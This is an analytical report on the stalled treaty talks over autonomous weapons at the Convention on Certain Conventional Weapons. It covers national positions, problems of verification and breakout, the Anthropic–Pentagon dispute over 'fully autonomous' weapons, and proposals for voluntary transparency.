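The United States favours voluntary norms. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, its delegates said after the September session that the experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new review. In March the American delegation had opposed the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgment and care". Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) reports that the United States still prefers "appropriate levels of human judgement", whereas France insists on keeping a human in the decision-making loop. The American phrase includes the word "levels" but refers to no scale, so the user decides which level is appropriate.

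Russia told the same preparatory meeting that the existing laws of war fully cover weapons with AI, and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It argued that these weapons could reduce harm. Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to decide what form it takes. Russia could then say that programming a drone to fly to a particular petrol station is enough control, even if nobody can stop the drone afterwards.

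China welcomed the experts' report, supported developing rules within the convention and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, but it did not ask for a treaty. The ban that China supported in 2018 covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started and that could also teach themselves new functions beyond what people expected, so a state could accept it and still build almost anything now under development.

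India also does not want rules that hold back legitimate research or stigmatize new technology, and it pointed out that states face different security conditions. It would rather the group kept discussing the issue and compared how governments apply the principles they have already agreed. These concerns are understandable for a country that worries about both China and Pakistan, though almost any state with a hostile neighbour could make a similar argument.

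Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Austria argued that differing national interpretations would undermine the law, and that another round of discussion would not settle questions still open after ten years of talks. Panama doubted whether the group was worth its cost without a mandate to negotiate, and proposed cutting its meetings to at most five days if they would only repeat earlier discussions. Switzerland also wanted binding rules but was open to combining them with political commitments.

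### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Supporters had some momentum going into the November review conference. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed drafting a protocol over fifteen days of negotiations in 2027 and another fifteen in 2028, while the seven-state group wanted to finish in one year.

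But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed account of what happened next. Løvold's organization, Lex International, wants a treaty, but the account includes specific wording and times. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of Schialer's proposal in square brackets, which mark text that not everyone accepts. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, but few delegates seemed to know what that term meant.

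At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all of those words. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft a text, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Swiss government called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

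Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to seek them elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggests that a separate treaty would attract many members. Le Poidevin reports that In den Bosch had warned in March of a breakaway treaty. South Africa also wants a negotiated agreement, but cautioned that moving the talks outside the convention could create rival forums and deepen the divisions.

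A treaty without the United States, Russia and China might still protect civilians by making some weapons disreputable. It would do much less to slow an arms race, because the states most likely to race would be outside it. Members may also leave if they feel threatened. Le Poidevin notes that several European countries have recently left the landmine ban because of threats from Russia. They had kept to the ban for years, but Russia was not bound by it.

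### How inspectors would check a limit

Suppose A and B agree that a person must approve every attack by an automatic gun. A wants to know whether B complies. Inspectors might proceed as follows:

1. B declares how many guns it has, where they are and which modes they offer.
2. Inspectors visit some of the sites and compare the guns with the declaration.
3. B demonstrates that a gun waits for approval before it fires.
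4. Inspectors examine the software to see whether the gun can also fire without approval. They record a digital fingerprint of it, called a hash, which will change if B alters the software.
5. Inspectors return without much warning and check that the fingerprints still match.
6. If B uses the guns, it shows records of who approved each attack.
7. If something looks wrong, A asks for an explanation, and the two governments decide whether B has broken the agreement.

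The first two steps resemble ordinary arms control. The third proves little, because a gun that waits during a demonstration may have another mode in which it does not. The fourth would resolve much of the doubt, but it requires B to show its rival how the gun works. The code might reveal which objects the gun ignores, what weather makes it fail and which decoys work against it.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspection has to reveal enough to prove that a state complies, but not so much that it exposes the state to attack. Agreement is possible only when the least access that would satisfy the rival is no more than the most that the state can safely give. Satellites let the Cold War superpowers count each other's missile silos without entering them, which kept the necessary access low. With autonomous weapons, the rival needs more access because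 the forbidden ability may exist only in the code, and the state can safely give little because the code is so useful to an enemy.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers' competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. These three cases account for nearly 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had good reason to fear inspections, since American intelligence used the UN inspections of the 1990s to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. The argument seems to fit autonomy well, though none of the three cases is about it. Turkey has stated in Geneva that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data.

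The trade-off is probably less severe if the limit requires a human act than if it sets a maximum level. B could build a separate lock into the firing circuit that opens only when it receives a signed message from an operator's console. Inspectors could take the lock apart without seeing the software that recognizes targets. To check a weapon's level on a broad scale of capability, they would need to know how well it plans, recognizes and adapts, which B wants to hide. But jamming would disable the gun, and B's technicians could bypass the lock once the inspectors had gone.

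### Records of human approval

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check the sixth step. For each attack, the owner would keep a sealed record of what the operator saw and ordered. It would give an international body only the record's hash, which discloses nothing about the contents. If someone later challenged the attack, the owner would produce the record and the body would recalculate the hash. A match would show that nobody had changed the record since the owner submitted its hash.

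The body could check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If 1% of a state's attacks lacked approval, a sample of 50 would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.4), and a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance. A state could leave an illegal attack out of its records, but the victim would know where the explosion was and could ask for the missing entry.

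These records have two serious gaps. First, a program could press the approval button, or a bored operator could press it every three seconds, and the records would still look fine. The second gap matters more for arms races, which mostly happen in peacetime. A state that has attacked nobody has no attacks to record, however many autonomous weapons it is building. Records from military exercises would help a little, but the state chooses what to do in its own exercises.

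### Building up to the line, and crossing it overnight

A numerical limit gives engineers a target to design for. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns. The major navies then built large numbers of cruisers almost exactly that big, so the maximum became the normal size. The treaty did slow the race in battleships.

An autonomy cap at level five could have a similar effect. A manufacturer could build a console that shows fifty targets and lets the operator approve them all with one button. The weapon would wait for a person, as the rule requires, but would behave almost like a level-six weapon. Or an officer could draw a line around a district and call everything military inside it a single group. In den Bosch's reading of "specific group of targets" should rule that out, but a real formation may contain anywhere from three to three hundred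 vehicles.

A state could not enlarge a cruiser overnight, but it may be able to raise a weapon's autonomy with a software update. Arms control specialists call a rapid move past a limit "breakout". In the race in which falling behind hurts, with a cap at level 1, A's best choice depends on *q*, the chance that B has secretly gone to level 2. A can expect −3.5 − 7.5*q* if it complies and −5.5 − 1.5*q* if it also goes to level 2, so breaking the cap is better for A whenever *q* is above one third. The threshold for arming was 44% when both states started at level 0, so A needs less suspicion to abandon the agreement under the cap.

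However, easy breakout also helps the state that has kept its word. If A can install the same kind of software a week after discovering B's breach, B has a lead for only a week. That is hardly worth breaking the limit for in a competition that lasts for years, but it would be more than enough in a war between swarms that could destroy each other within minutes. A cap should therefore be more stable for weapons that wear an enemy down slowly than for those that could decide a war at once, although a limit would be most valuable for the second kind.

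Secret software also needs testing, because an army that switched on a mode it had never used might shoot down its own aircraft. That risk gives governments some reason to hesitate, though they can do much of the testing secretly in simulation.

The Geneva text does not settle how to treat modified weapons. France listed legal reviews of modified systems among the missing elements, along with limits on a system's ability to change the parameters of its own mission. The United States also named modifications as a subject that needed more work. Until governments agree on when an update creates a new weapon, a state could comply with a limit, then change the software and maintain that the weapon was still the same one.

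The Dutch simulation, in which a cap made races less common, left all of this out by assuming that both states always obeyed.

### "Fully autonomous" in a contract

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 shows how much can depend on the wording of a level, even between parties in the same country. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its AI model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use the model for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors, and Anthropic went to court.

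The two sides were using different categories. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, meant weapons that take people out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and attacking targets. The American directive also covers supervised weapons, so Phalanx is autonomous in the Pentagon's sense but not "fully autonomous" in Amodei's. A reader who missed the word "fully" could think Anthropic objected to weapons the Navy has used for decades.

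Better definitions would still not have ended the argument, because much of it was about who should decide. The Pentagon did not accept that a supplier could set limits on lawful military operations, even though a spokesman said the department did not want AI weapons that operated without human involvement. States have a similar objection to treaties, and a government may refuse to let anyone else forbid a weapon that it has no plans to build.

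OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. It reportedly provided that the company's models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where human control was required. That limit depends on American policy, which does not require a person to approve every attack, and the government can weaken the limit by rewriting the policy. A treaty that required each state to keep whatever human control its own rules demanded would have the same defect.

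Neither contract solves the problem of inspection. A supplier may know little about how its customer uses a model on a classified network. The American military kept using Claude in the war against Iran after the dispute began.

### Openness without a treaty

Since a binding limit is unlikely before 2028, some governments would rather start with transparency. The United States has suggested that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply the laws of war to autonomous weapons. It called this a confidence-building measure that would be useful whatever happened to the treaty. India supports a similar exchange of good practice. Congress already requires the Pentagon to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and fields, and other governments could publish similar reports.

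Horowitz and Scharre suggested a more practical measure in 2021, an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. It would be modeled on a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union that set rules for how their ships should behave when they met at sea. A new version might set rules for unmanned vessels that approach a rival's fleet, or require them to carry a signal that shows they are operating autonomously. A signal and a telephone call might have helped the American players in RAND's wargame, who could not understand why a Chinese destroyer was blockading a port.

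These measures don't require a common scale or inspection of code. They also address misunderstandings, which a cap would do little about. If two states are arming because each has misread the other, a frank account of what a weapon does and who supervises it could help more than an agreement about level five.

The main objection is that states will disclose only what suits them. Governments that want to look strong will describe their best systems, and those that want to look restrained will describe their rules, which a rival cannot check. Treaty supporters also suspect that voluntary exchanges are a way to put off binding rules, and Austria's complaint about more discussion would apply equally to more exchanges. This suspicion is reasonable given what happened in November, but it is an argument only against using transparency as a substitute for a treaty.

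Publishing national rules would be the easiest first step, because it reveals nothing about how a weapon works. The American directive of 2023 has been unusually useful because foreign officials can read exactly what limits it sets. According to 谭, in late September the government had still not published the new version due that month.
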